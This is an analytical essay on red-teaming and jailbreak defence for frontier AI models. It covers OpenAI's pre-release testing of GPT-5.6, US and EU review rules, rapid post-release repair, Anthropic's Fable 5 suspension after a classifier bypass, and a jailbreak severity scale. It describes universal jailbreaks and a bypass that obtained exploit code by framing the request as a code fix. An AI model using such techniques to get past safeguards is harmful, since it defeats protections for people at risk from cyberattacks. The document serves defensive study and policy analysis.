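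When a developer is deciding whether to launch, the design is mostly settled, but the developer can still change the launch date, who gets access and what the model will do for each user. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI compiled an internal report on the defences, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company then decided that the defences were sufficient "for the preview period". This decision was narrower than approving release to everyone, and it allowed a small launch while testing continued.

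Developers can still use early findings after the system changes. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to produce many more prompts like the ones testers had written. A classifier then checked whether the language model in front of the image generator had refused each prompt or rewritten it safely. A developer can run a test like this on every later version for very little money, but it gradually becomes a static test, which mainly shows that old faults haven't come back. Human testers can still notice things that nobody thought to check. Those who tried GPT-4o's speech mode found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, and OpenAI built a defence and a test in response.

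Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks of this kind of red teaming. It takes a lot of time and money, and a smaller company may not be able to afford it. Testers may discover a jailbreak that would help criminals if it leaked. Early access gives testers with research or business interests an advantage over rivals. As models improve, judging whether an answer is dangerous takes more expertise.

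They also think red teaming needs thresholds set by someone outside the company, and rules about who is accountable for the risks it uncovers. These seem to me too important to leave until the end of a schedule, because without them the company can launch even when testers report bad results.

### How OpenAI and its testers attacked GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 is a good test of the argument because OpenAI put unusual effort into reviewing it and published a fairly detailed account. The models are Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the smallest. Under its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI rates all three "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, which is below the highest level, "Critical".

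OpenAI trained the models to refuse dangerous requests and added several other defences. In Sol and Terra, classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the answer while another check determines whether it is harmful. For all three models, a fast classifier picks out conversations on sensitive topics, and a second model reasons about whether to block the answer. OpenAI can also further review and ban accounts that repeatedly raise suspicion. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, this monitoring system flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology material and 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity material.

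OpenAI first attacked the defences with its own programs, which looked for universal jailbreaks using several methods, including reinforcement learning. The search took over 700,000 hours of computing time, measured in A100 graphics processors, or roughly a month's work for a thousand of these chips.

OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks that can each take hundreds of steps. This is a demanding test because a jailbreak that works for one answer may fail halfway through a long task, or may make the model's output too poor to be useful. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly affected its performance. With the defences on, the attacker could solve 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI changed the defences, the figure fell to zero.

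The zero is weaker evidence than the size of the search suggests. The search was adaptive, but the last measurement replayed an attack that the programs had found against an earlier version. The zero shows only that OpenAI repaired that fault. Learning whether the repaired system was any harder to break would require a comparable search against it from the start.

Four private red-teaming organisations worked alongside the programs. They got access on 3 June and tested for more than a month, using both human experts and automated attacks. They concentrated on universal jailbreaks, defined here as attacks that produced forbidden answers on multiple examples. OpenAI then tried the successful ones on longer tasks. The teams had grey-box access, meaning they could see the reasoning of the model that decides what to block and immediately learn how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI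 changed the defences as the reports arrived and says it had dealt with all of these teams' findings before launch.

OpenAI had worked with these organisations on earlier models and sees this as an advantage, because they already know its rules and can build on old attacks. That is plausible, and it partly answers the complaint that a short review leaves testers no time to learn the system. But a firm that hopes to be invited back may be less willing to embarrass its client, and Ahmad and colleagues list independence among the main reasons to use outsiders.

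AISI, a government body, received the same kind of inside information as the private teams, along with the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. Over several rounds, AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI changed the system in response. In every round up to the launch, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some of them kept working through long tasks such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it. They didn't seem to make the model worse at public tests of hacking skill.

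OpenAI describes its response to these findings more cautiously than its response to the private teams. By launch, it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that AISI reported. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

The same cycle underlies both sets of tests. When a report comes in, OpenAI reproduces the jailbreak to confirm that it works, judges how serious it is, changes the defence, and tests again. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company also adds the jailbreak to its regular tests to check for similar failures later. Each cycle blocks a known jailbreak, but AISI's results suggest that the underlying weakness remained, much as Hamm and Mehra's small network kept failing against new attacks after each round of retraining.

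AISI did this within hours, although OpenAI had already used a lot of computing time on the same problem. AISI may have better attackers, the policy wording may have helped, or some of the repairs may have opened new gaps. The published account doesn't show which explanation is right, but a developer who had relied only on their own automated search would have greatly overestimated this defence.

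### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI thinks that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and never claimed that GPT-5.6 was free of them. It aims to make them so laborious to find that most attackers give up. On this view, AISI's success is a reason to keep repairing the defence, and would be a reason to cancel the launch only if real attackers could repeat it easily.

There is some evidence that they couldn't. AISI and the private teams could see how the classifiers had judged each attempt, which is valuable help. Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON succeeded mostly through repeated attempts with feedback, so removing that feedback should slow an attacker down. FAR.AI's trial of publicly documented techniques also failed to produce a universal jailbreak for Sol. But neither result shows how long a skilled attacker with an ordinary account would need, which is the most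 important figure here and could be days or months.

OpenAI also worries much less about narrow jailbreaks than universal ones, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attack would soon become impractical and the results would suffer. I find this convincing for narrow jailbreaks, but AISI's were universal, and some kept working through exactly the long tasks that OpenAI treats as difficult.

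The main obstacles for an attacker with one of AISI's jailbreaks would be the chance of losing his account and the limits of Sol itself. OpenAI had Sol work for days on widely used, well-protected software, including browsers. Sol found flaws and some components of an attack, but never produced a complete one. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, gave Sol 197 problems involving current software and hardware. Sol solved 19, and none of the nine hardest. But its successes included finding a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system that let people with read-only access change or delete data.

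This seems to be the strongest of OpenAI's reasons, but it depends more on the model being weak at hacking than on the defence being good. It will become less persuasive as models get better at hacking, even if the defences stay just as good. The same review results could justify releasing GPT-5.6 but not its successor.

Delaying release also has a drawback. OpenAI believes that defenders gain more than attackers from wide access, because Sol is better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. It says in the system card that this advantage may shrink as models improve. During the preview, the blogger thezvi wrote in *GPT-5.6* that releasing Sol quickly would probably make the world safer from cyberattacks if OpenAI's classifiers were good at telling defensive work from attacks. He guessed that the layers of defence were robust in practice for the time being. However,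 he was commenting on the system card before OpenAI added a section on AISI's tests of the defences for the public launch.

To make up for the remaining weaknesses, OpenAI launched with strict settings. It says Sol's cybersecurity defences block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier models' defences did. They also interrupt some legitimate work, so users can send a blocked request to a less capable model. OpenAI limited the most sensitive abilities to verified security professionals and biologists, and it kept running the automated attacks after launch.

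AISI broke the defence in every round and expected to do so again, but the models still came out on 9 July. The review improved the defence, since OpenAI repaired faults that attackers might otherwise have found. It is harder to say how much the review influenced the decision to release, or what result would have stopped the launch. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that it will sometimes postpone a model that falls short of its standards. To check whether it applied those standards consistently, outsiders would have needed to know before testing began which results would count as a failure.

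### What governments ask for

In the United States, the rules on access before release are voluntary. President Trump signed an executive order on them on 2 June 2026, the day before OpenAI's private testers started work on GPT-5.6. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to design a framework through which developers could share their most capable models with the government. The framework covers models whose hacking abilities exceed a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models those are.

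Developers who take part can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to give the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. People sometimes mistake this for the 30 days before the public launch, which may come later. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer who offered three days would still be within the terms. The order expressly creates no requirement for a licence or permission to release a model.

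The order covers measuring what a model can do in much more detail than attacking its defences. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order contains no specifics on safety testing. Agencies could use the access to look for jailbreaks, but they could also satisfy the order by measuring the model's hacking skill and helping to choose which defenders get it first. The Commerce Department already ran a voluntary programme to evaluate models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic joined earlier, and Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to give the government access to their models.

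Voluntary arrangements can still strongly influence a release. OpenAI had planned a wider launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it gave the models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It launched them publicly 13 days later. The Commerce Department approved the public launch after further tests, according to an Axios report cited in Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. Axios relied on one unnamed source, and the department didn't immediately respond to questions from Reuters.

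OpenAI agreed to the request but objected to making the process routine. It argued that such a process keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and network defenders, and said it had agreed only because this looked like the quickest way to a wide release. The preview still had some value for testing. Outside red teams kept working throughout, and OpenAI used it to check whether its defences were hindering legitimate customers. A red team can't easily answer that question, because its members are trying to do things the defence is supposed to stop.

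Companies can sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they are complying with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the chapter on safety and security, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), is relevant only to the small number of companies that make the most advanced models.

Before launch, a company that signs the code must write a safety framework and decide how much risk it will accept, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and the measures taken against them before putting the model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. After launch, it must keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents, within five days for a serious cybersecurity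 breach and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The final version of the Code also requires independent outsiders to evaluate the model, although there was talk during drafting of dropping this requirement. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exemptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already met the Code's terms, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The exemption for similar models could cover many releases, since companies often release slightly improved versions of models they already sell. This exemption is reasonable only if we can learn enough about a new version from the results for the previous one.

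The American framework offers officials the model but doesn't commit them to testing its defences. The European Code gives them a report that covers the defences, but the company writes it. A regulator who wanted to repeat AISI's work on GPT-5.6 would need both the model and the inside information OpenAI supplied.

### How long the review should last

The length of the American access period was disputed. A May draft of the order would have allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted to cut this to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version settled on 30 days. Developers have understandable reasons to want a short period, since every week of delay costs them sales and keeps a useful tool from their customers. A long period can also defeat its own purpose if the developer keeps changing the model and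 the testers end up with an old version.

Judging by GPT-5.6, two weeks is ample time for a good team with inside information to find one serious jailbreak. Fixing it takes longer, because the developer has to reproduce the attack, repair the defence, check that the repair doesn't block too much legitimate work, and give the testers a new version. Suppose each round takes a week, including a day for the attack. Then 14 days allow two rounds, 30 days allow four, and 90 days allow twelve. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why cutting the period from 90 days to 14 could matter a great deal even if testers find their first jailbreak on the first day.

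The last round of testing is the most likely to be cut short. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but couldn't verify OpenAI's final repair. A rule guaranteeing testers a few days with the finished version might therefore do more good than one adding several weeks at the start.

AISI found a universal jailbreak in every round of testing GPT-5.6, so more rounds might not have produced a defence it couldn't break. A developer who promised to keep testing until nobody could break the defence might never launch anything. The developer could instead decide in advance how many hours of skilled work a break should require, and delay the launch until testers need at least that long. OpenAI's stated aim for GPT-5.6 was that attackers should have to spend "considerable time and effort".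 The launch would be easier to judge if OpenAI had said how many hours that meant, and whether it was counting the hours needed by a tester who could see the classifiers' verdicts or by an attacker with an ordinary account.

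## The case for continuing to test and repair after release

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 knowing that AISI could still break its defences, and it expected to keep repairing them after launch. Some people think developers who host their own models should plan from the start to make such repairs. Because no review finds every weakness and attackers keep learning, they think the most important things are how quickly a developer finds and repairs a break, and whether it does so before anyone uses the break to do harm.

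Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) named this approach in *Rapid Response*. They pointed out that people had publicly broken some of the best new defences for language models within hours of release, and that a decade of work on defending image recognition systems had brought little progress. They proposed that developers put less effort into building one defence that resists every attack, and more into watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each kind soon after it appears.

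Quick repairs can partly make up for a defence that breaks often. Suppose attackers find a new universal jailbreak every 30 days, and the developer takes ten days to notice and repair each one. The service is then open to attack a third of the time. If the developer cuts the repair time to five days, it is open a sixth of the time, the same as with a stronger defence that breaks every 60 days and takes ten days to repair. Halving the repair time may well be easier than making breaks half as frequent. However, this calculation measures only how long the service is exposed, and attackers need only one day to do some kinds of harm.

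### From a report to a repair

Before repairing a defence, a developer has to learn that it can be broken. One way is a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report weaknesses. Dark Reading's *'Constitutional Classifiers' Technique Mitigates GenAI Jailbreaks* reports that Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs bounties, to have 183 people attack its classifiers for more than 3,000 hours. In February 2025 Anthropic also let the public try a demo for a week. Both exercises had an end date, so they were closer to a review than to continuous testing.

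In July 2026 Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get hacking help from Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, called this a big change because ChatGPT's bug bounty still didn't accept jailbreaks.

A bounty reveals only the jailbreaks that people choose to report, and someone who plans to use one has good reason to keep quiet. The developer therefore also has to monitor what users do. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy has "real costs for us with customers".

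*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to search such records automatically. A program separates a suspicious prompt into the harmful request and the wording that seems meant to get it past the defences. It then combines that wording with other harmful requests and checks whether the model answers them. If the model does, the wording is probably a jailbreak that works for many purposes, even if it is unlike any seen before.

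The next step is to reproduce the attack, and some reports fail this test. Shortly after Fable 5 came out, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its restrictions. Anthropic replied that some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable at all and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company also said that talking the model out of a refusal leaves the separate classifiers in place. This was Anthropic's own assessment, and an outsider would need the full conversations to check it.

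If the attack works, the developer rates its severity to decide how urgently to act. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it will start putting temporary measures in place as soon as it confirms the most serious kind of jailbreak, and that it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. A lasting repair usually means retraining a classifier, which is much quicker than retraining the assistant, whose built-in refusals are often months behind the latest attacks, as Piet and colleagues note.

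The last step is to test the repaired version with the reported attack, variations on it and plenty of harmless requests. The developer should also rerun older attacks, since a repair can bring back an old weakness, as it did in Hamm and Mehra's digit-reading network.

### How Anthropic rates a jailbreak

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale alongside the HackerOne programme. The scale covers jailbreaks that help with hacking and scores each one on four axes.

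| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has | No further | Expert-level work, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works for | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
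| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

The four scores add up to a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

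Anthropic can raise the calculated level but not lower it. It might raise the level if the jailbreak has already been used to find a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another that has not yet been repaired.

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do, so the same behaviour can get a different score a few years later. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell would have been serious at that time, when supposedly no other tool could find it, but would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects it.

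This is a sensible way to decide what to repair first but a poor measure of a defence's strength. A jailbreak could get past every classifier and still count as informational because a weaker model would have given the same help. The low discoverability score for a secret jailbreak is also slightly optimistic, because a trusted reporter can promise to keep the technique secret but can't know whether someone else has found it.

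The Frontier Model Forum's later framework uses much the same four axes, each scored from zero to three. Tom's Hardware reports that the framework groups them into severity and likelihood. It also reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

### Training on a few observed jailbreaks

A developer who sees a new jailbreak wants to block its variants too, since the next attacker will probably change the wording. Peng and colleagues tested whether a handful of examples is enough to do this. They used six jailbreaking strategies against three language models, each protected by an input classifier. For each strategy, they had another language model write 1,000 imitations of the observed jailbreaks, aimed at other harmful requests. They trained the classifier on the imitations and on harmless requests, then adjusted its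 threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

Given one example of each strategy, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and that of variants the researchers had left out of the training by 93.6%. Without the imitations, about 12% of attacks across both groups still worked, compared with 1.3% with the full thousand imitations.

After retraining, the classifier refused only slightly more of the harmless requests in a collection of ordinary chats. Peng and colleagues think this was partly because the training had taught it what requests in that collection look like. They also had a language model write rules that match the text of known jailbreaks. These rules worked well against new attacks of the same kind but noticeably worse against the variants.

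The results on the variants suggest that the classifier had learned something general about each strategy. But the researchers prepared the variants in advance as a stand-in for attackers who adapt, and nobody designed an attack against the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the repairs worked might be able to exploit them.

Piet and colleagues later tested a similar idea on 3,900 jailbreaks that people had shared online and 19,650 harmless requests, dating from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own verdicts, which required no human labelling after the first month, cut the misses from 4% to 0.3% at a setting where it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests.

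This worked because popular jailbreaks changed gradually, so the detector could usually recognise a new one by its resemblance to older ones. The method fails with a completely new kind of attack, which the detector may label harmless and then learn to allow. The separate monitoring program caught some of these attacks that the detector had missed. It was less accurate than the detector on ordinary jailbreaks, missing 4.1% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless requests, so Piet and colleagues would use it to alert human analysts.

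The study assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to avoid it. It is good evidence that a fixed detector goes out of date even when nobody is targeting it, and that retraining can correct this with few resources. An attacker determined to evade the detector would be a much harder test.

Other researchers have built defences that repair themselves while in use. *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) describes a system that saves each jailbreak it detects, pairs it with a refusal and trains the model on the pairs. The classifier in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) took between 2 and 38 updates to reach its best performance against each new wave of attacks, with a median of 2, compared with 4 for Llama Guard, an existing classifier. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) uses several AI agents that consult and update stored knowledge about suspicious prompts and answers. Its reported F1 score, which combines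 missed attacks and false alarms, is 95.8%. All these figures come from the systems' own designers, and designers' tests of their own defences have often been too easy.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The Fable 5 episode is a high-stakes example of repair after release. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer defences. Only a small group of partners received Mythos, for defensive security work. According to Anthropic, its own teams, the US government, AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's defences before the launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak. CyberScoop reported the figure as 1,000 hours.

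Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the defences in the month before launch. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin", which is meant to ensure that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only harmless material.

Amazon researchers soon found a way past some of the defences. Politico reported that Amazon raised its concerns with senior officials on Thursday 11 June, and a Politico source said the government had asked for Amazon's opinion of the model. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* gives differing accounts of the next day. Administration officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A source familiar with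 Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to remove it and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off both models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, and the replies stopped at 9:59 that evening.

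Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says she appears to be the only outside expert who has read it. The researchers gave Fable some programs with known flaws and others with planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the fixes.

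Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only test scripts, but both may be describing the same thing, because people often test whether a flaw is fixed by trying to exploit it.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new defences and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted its restrictions on Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. The new classifier raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, and when it does, the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

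Like OpenAI's score of zero after it repaired GPT-5.6, the figure of over 99% shows only that the developer closed a known gap.

### Whether the bypass mattered

Anthropic thinks the bypass was harmless. It found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these findings are right, an attacker would have gained nothing by using Fable, and the jailbreak would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. But Anthropic drew up the scale after taking this position, so the rating gives little independent support for it.

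Luta Security goes further and denies that this was a bypass at all. Moussouris argues that defenders need a model to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and that developers can't remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. In a passage Willison quotes, she told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her. Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the restrictions, though she says her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report.

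The government's case is harder to assess because most of it comes from unnamed officials, and Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the concern. Semafor reported the most serious claim, that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the technique. Financial Express notes that it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said that officials had never raised this with the company and that it blocks access from China. Senator Warner asked whether the government was really acting on national security concerns, given its hostility to Anthropic, according to CyberScoop.

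The available technical evidence supports Anthropic's position on the danger. Anthropic's claim about other models is specific, and an outsider with Amazon's report could check it. Anthropic is less convincing when it describes the bypass as a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. In its published list of what Fable's classifiers should stop, it includes writing exploits among the "high-risk" activities and says it blocks their automatic generation. The classifiers therefore seem to have let through something they were meant to stop, even if this exploit was useless to an attacker.

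Amazon found the bypass within about two days of launch, after thousands of hours of earlier testing, and this matters more for the question of when to test. The earlier testers may have missed it, or seen it and thought it too minor to report, since they were mainly looking for universal jailbreaks. Either way, release brought in people with different aims who looked in different places.

The suspension is a less useful guide to how long repairs take. Fable was unavailable for nearly three weeks, but Anthropic spent part of that time reviewing the evidence and negotiating with officials. With the model turned off, nobody could use the bypass while Anthropic worked on a fix. Developers normally repair a model that people are still using. Anthropic argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, companies would have to stop releasing new ones. An agreed severity scale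 might have helped both sides, if they had also agreed on who would do the scoring.

### Harm before the repair

Somebody may exploit a flaw in a released defence before the developer repairs it. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer notices a harmful answer only after the user has received it. They accept that repairing the defence afterwards is inadequate where a single answer could do great damage. It works better when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the developer has time to notice and intervene. It also helps if people tend to try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting the model to swear, before they use it for anything dangerous.

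IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) describes a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The users of 560 accounts had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and the users of 54 had used it to help them move around inside networks they had already broken into. The bans stopped these people from getting more help through those accounts, but they could keep the malware.

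The study also suggests that deciding which users to deal with first is getting harder. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so using many techniques is no longer a sign of expertise. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. These figures cover only people Anthropic caught, and nobody knows how many it missed.

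Whether repair is fast enough therefore depends on the kind of harm. A developer might promise in a safety case to repair any break within a month. That could be reasonable if a hacking campaign would take longer than a month, but it would help little if an attacker could get everything he needed in a weekend. Anthropic reasoned similarly about biology. It launched Fable with classifiers it knew would wrongly block many legitimate biologists, because the harm from misuse "could potentially be catastrophic".

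### The burden on honest users

A repair usually blocks some legitimate work along with the attack. Users had complained that Fable was too restrictive even before the suspension, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, and the new classifier made it more restrictive. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that defenders do routine coding and debugging all day. She also points out that attackers can use other models to find the same flaws.

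False alarms are a particular problem for developers who repair a defence often. They are under pressure to close each new jailbreak quickly, and the people who report jailbreaks are rarely affected by the false alarms. If every repair makes the classifier a little stricter, the model gradually becomes less useful, even though each repair seemed reasonable. Developers need to sometimes loosen the defence, and to count false alarms as carefully as jailbreaks.

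Anthropic has most recently responded by applying different settings to different people. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company expanded a programme that blocks verified security professionals less often. The lowest of its three tiers covers work such as analysing malware. The middle tier adds authorised simulated attacks, and the highest is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids.

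Anthropic tried the settings on ten simulated hacking operations, with five attempts at each. For an ordinary user, the defences blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the lowest tier of access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With the middle tier, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

Anthropic can relax the defence for people it trusts while leaving it strict for everyone else. But this makes the identity checks part of the defence, since someone who stole a middle-tier account could do tasks like these with almost nothing blocked. Red teams now need to attack the application process too. Anthropic still blocks the most dangerous actions in the middle tier, such as deploying ransomware, and keeps data to look for misuse. Individual researchers can't currently join that tier, which excludes some people who are good at finding flaws.

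### Whether a changing defence is a strong one

Researchers in image recognition have also tried defences that change while in use, adjusting either the network or each new picture before giving an answer. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine of these defences, and all nine performed worse than their designers had reported. In the worst case, accuracy under attack was 3.7% rather than the reported 51%, even though the defence took 518 times as long to run as the underlying fixed network.

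Four of the defences scored between 1 and 5.5 percentage points lower under attack than the fixed networks they were supposed to improve. For one of these, the designers had replayed attacks prepared against the fixed network. But their attack program returned the original picture whenever it couldn't find an alteration that worked, so most of the pictures they replayed were unaltered. The defence scored 60.9% on that test. When Croce and colleagues replayed properly altered pictures, it scored 52.2%, compared with 53.9% for the fixed network.

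One defence did raise accuracy under attack from zero to about 34%, though it took 176 times as long to run, and Croce and colleagues still thought the approach was promising. The comparison with a patched chatbot is also fairly loose, because these defences adjusted to each picture they were given, while a developer who retrains a classifier can use everything she has seen so far. In both cases, though, changing a defence stops attacks designed for something else, and this can easily be mistaken for strength.

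A developer can repair a defence every week and stop the old jailbreaks each time, while testers keep finding new ones, as AISI did in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI's repairs. A better sign of improvement than old jailbreaks failing would be that each new universal jailbreak took a skilled team longer to find than the last. Measuring that requires a version that doesn't change, so even a developer who repairs constantly has a reason to freeze a copy for testers.

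## How much more attackers find when they have longer

A developer who freezes a copy of a defence for testers has to decide how long to let them attack it. Once the system is public, more people will attack it, and they can continue for as long as it stays in use. Testers with more time would find some of the same breaks first. How many depends on whether the testers keep finding new breaks at the same pace, and on whether the public attackers are better at finding them.

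### What a clean result leaves open

The numbers in this example are invented. Testers attack a defence for 2,000 hours in total and find no universal jailbreak. Suppose that finds come at random, at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of finding nothing in $T$ hours is then $e^{-\lambda T}$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda T$ is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

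$$\lambda \approx \frac{3}{2{,}000} = 0.0015 \text{ finds per hour},$$

or one find every 667 hours. If the true rate were any higher, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of finding nothing.

Suppose the developer releases the system and the public spends 10,000 hours a week attacking it. At 0.0015 finds per hour, that would be 15 finds a week. The true rate may be zero, but the clean test doesn't rule out 15 a week. To bring the bound down to one find a week, the testers would need 30,000 hours without a find, which is about 15 people working full-time for a year.

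The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant. It may fall, because people find the easy jailbreaks first, or rise, because they learn how the defence behaves and tell one another. The calculation also assumes that the public is as skilled as the testers. Most people are probably much less skilled, which would make 15 too high. But a few may be much better, or may know a technique that none of the testers tried, and any one of them could post a working jailbreak online. Some of the 15 finds may also be the same jailbreak, found by different people.

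### Anthropic's closed bounty and public demo

Anthropic ran two trials of its classifiers that come close to testing this arithmetic. In the closed bounty on HackerOne, participants had to use a single jailbreak to get detailed answers to a list of forbidden questions. The task was much the same in the public demo of February 2025, but anyone could join. The table combines figures from Anthropic's account of the two trials with Sharma and colleagues' estimate, based on usage logs, of the hours spent on the bounty.

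| | Closed bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 |

The public demo produced one find in a week, while the bounty's invited testers made none in two months. These results are compatible with an equally strong defence and equally good attackers both times. Finding nothing in the bounty's 4,720 hours is consistent with a rate of up to 3 finds in that time, or about 2.4 in the demo's 3,700 hours, and one find is well within that.

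The trials also differed in ways that make a close comparison unwise. The demo covered only chemical weapons. An automated grader judged whether each answer was detailed enough. Anthropic admits this gave attackers faster feedback than a real criminal would get, since a criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. It says that on its real service it would have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and perhaps updated the classifiers.

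The timing of successes in the demo casts doubt on the constant-rate assumption. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two, although Anthropic judged only one of their jailbreaks to be fully universal. Anyone who had stopped the test after five days would have reported no successes. If success had been equally likely on each of the seven days, the chance of all four successes falling in the last two would have been under 1%.

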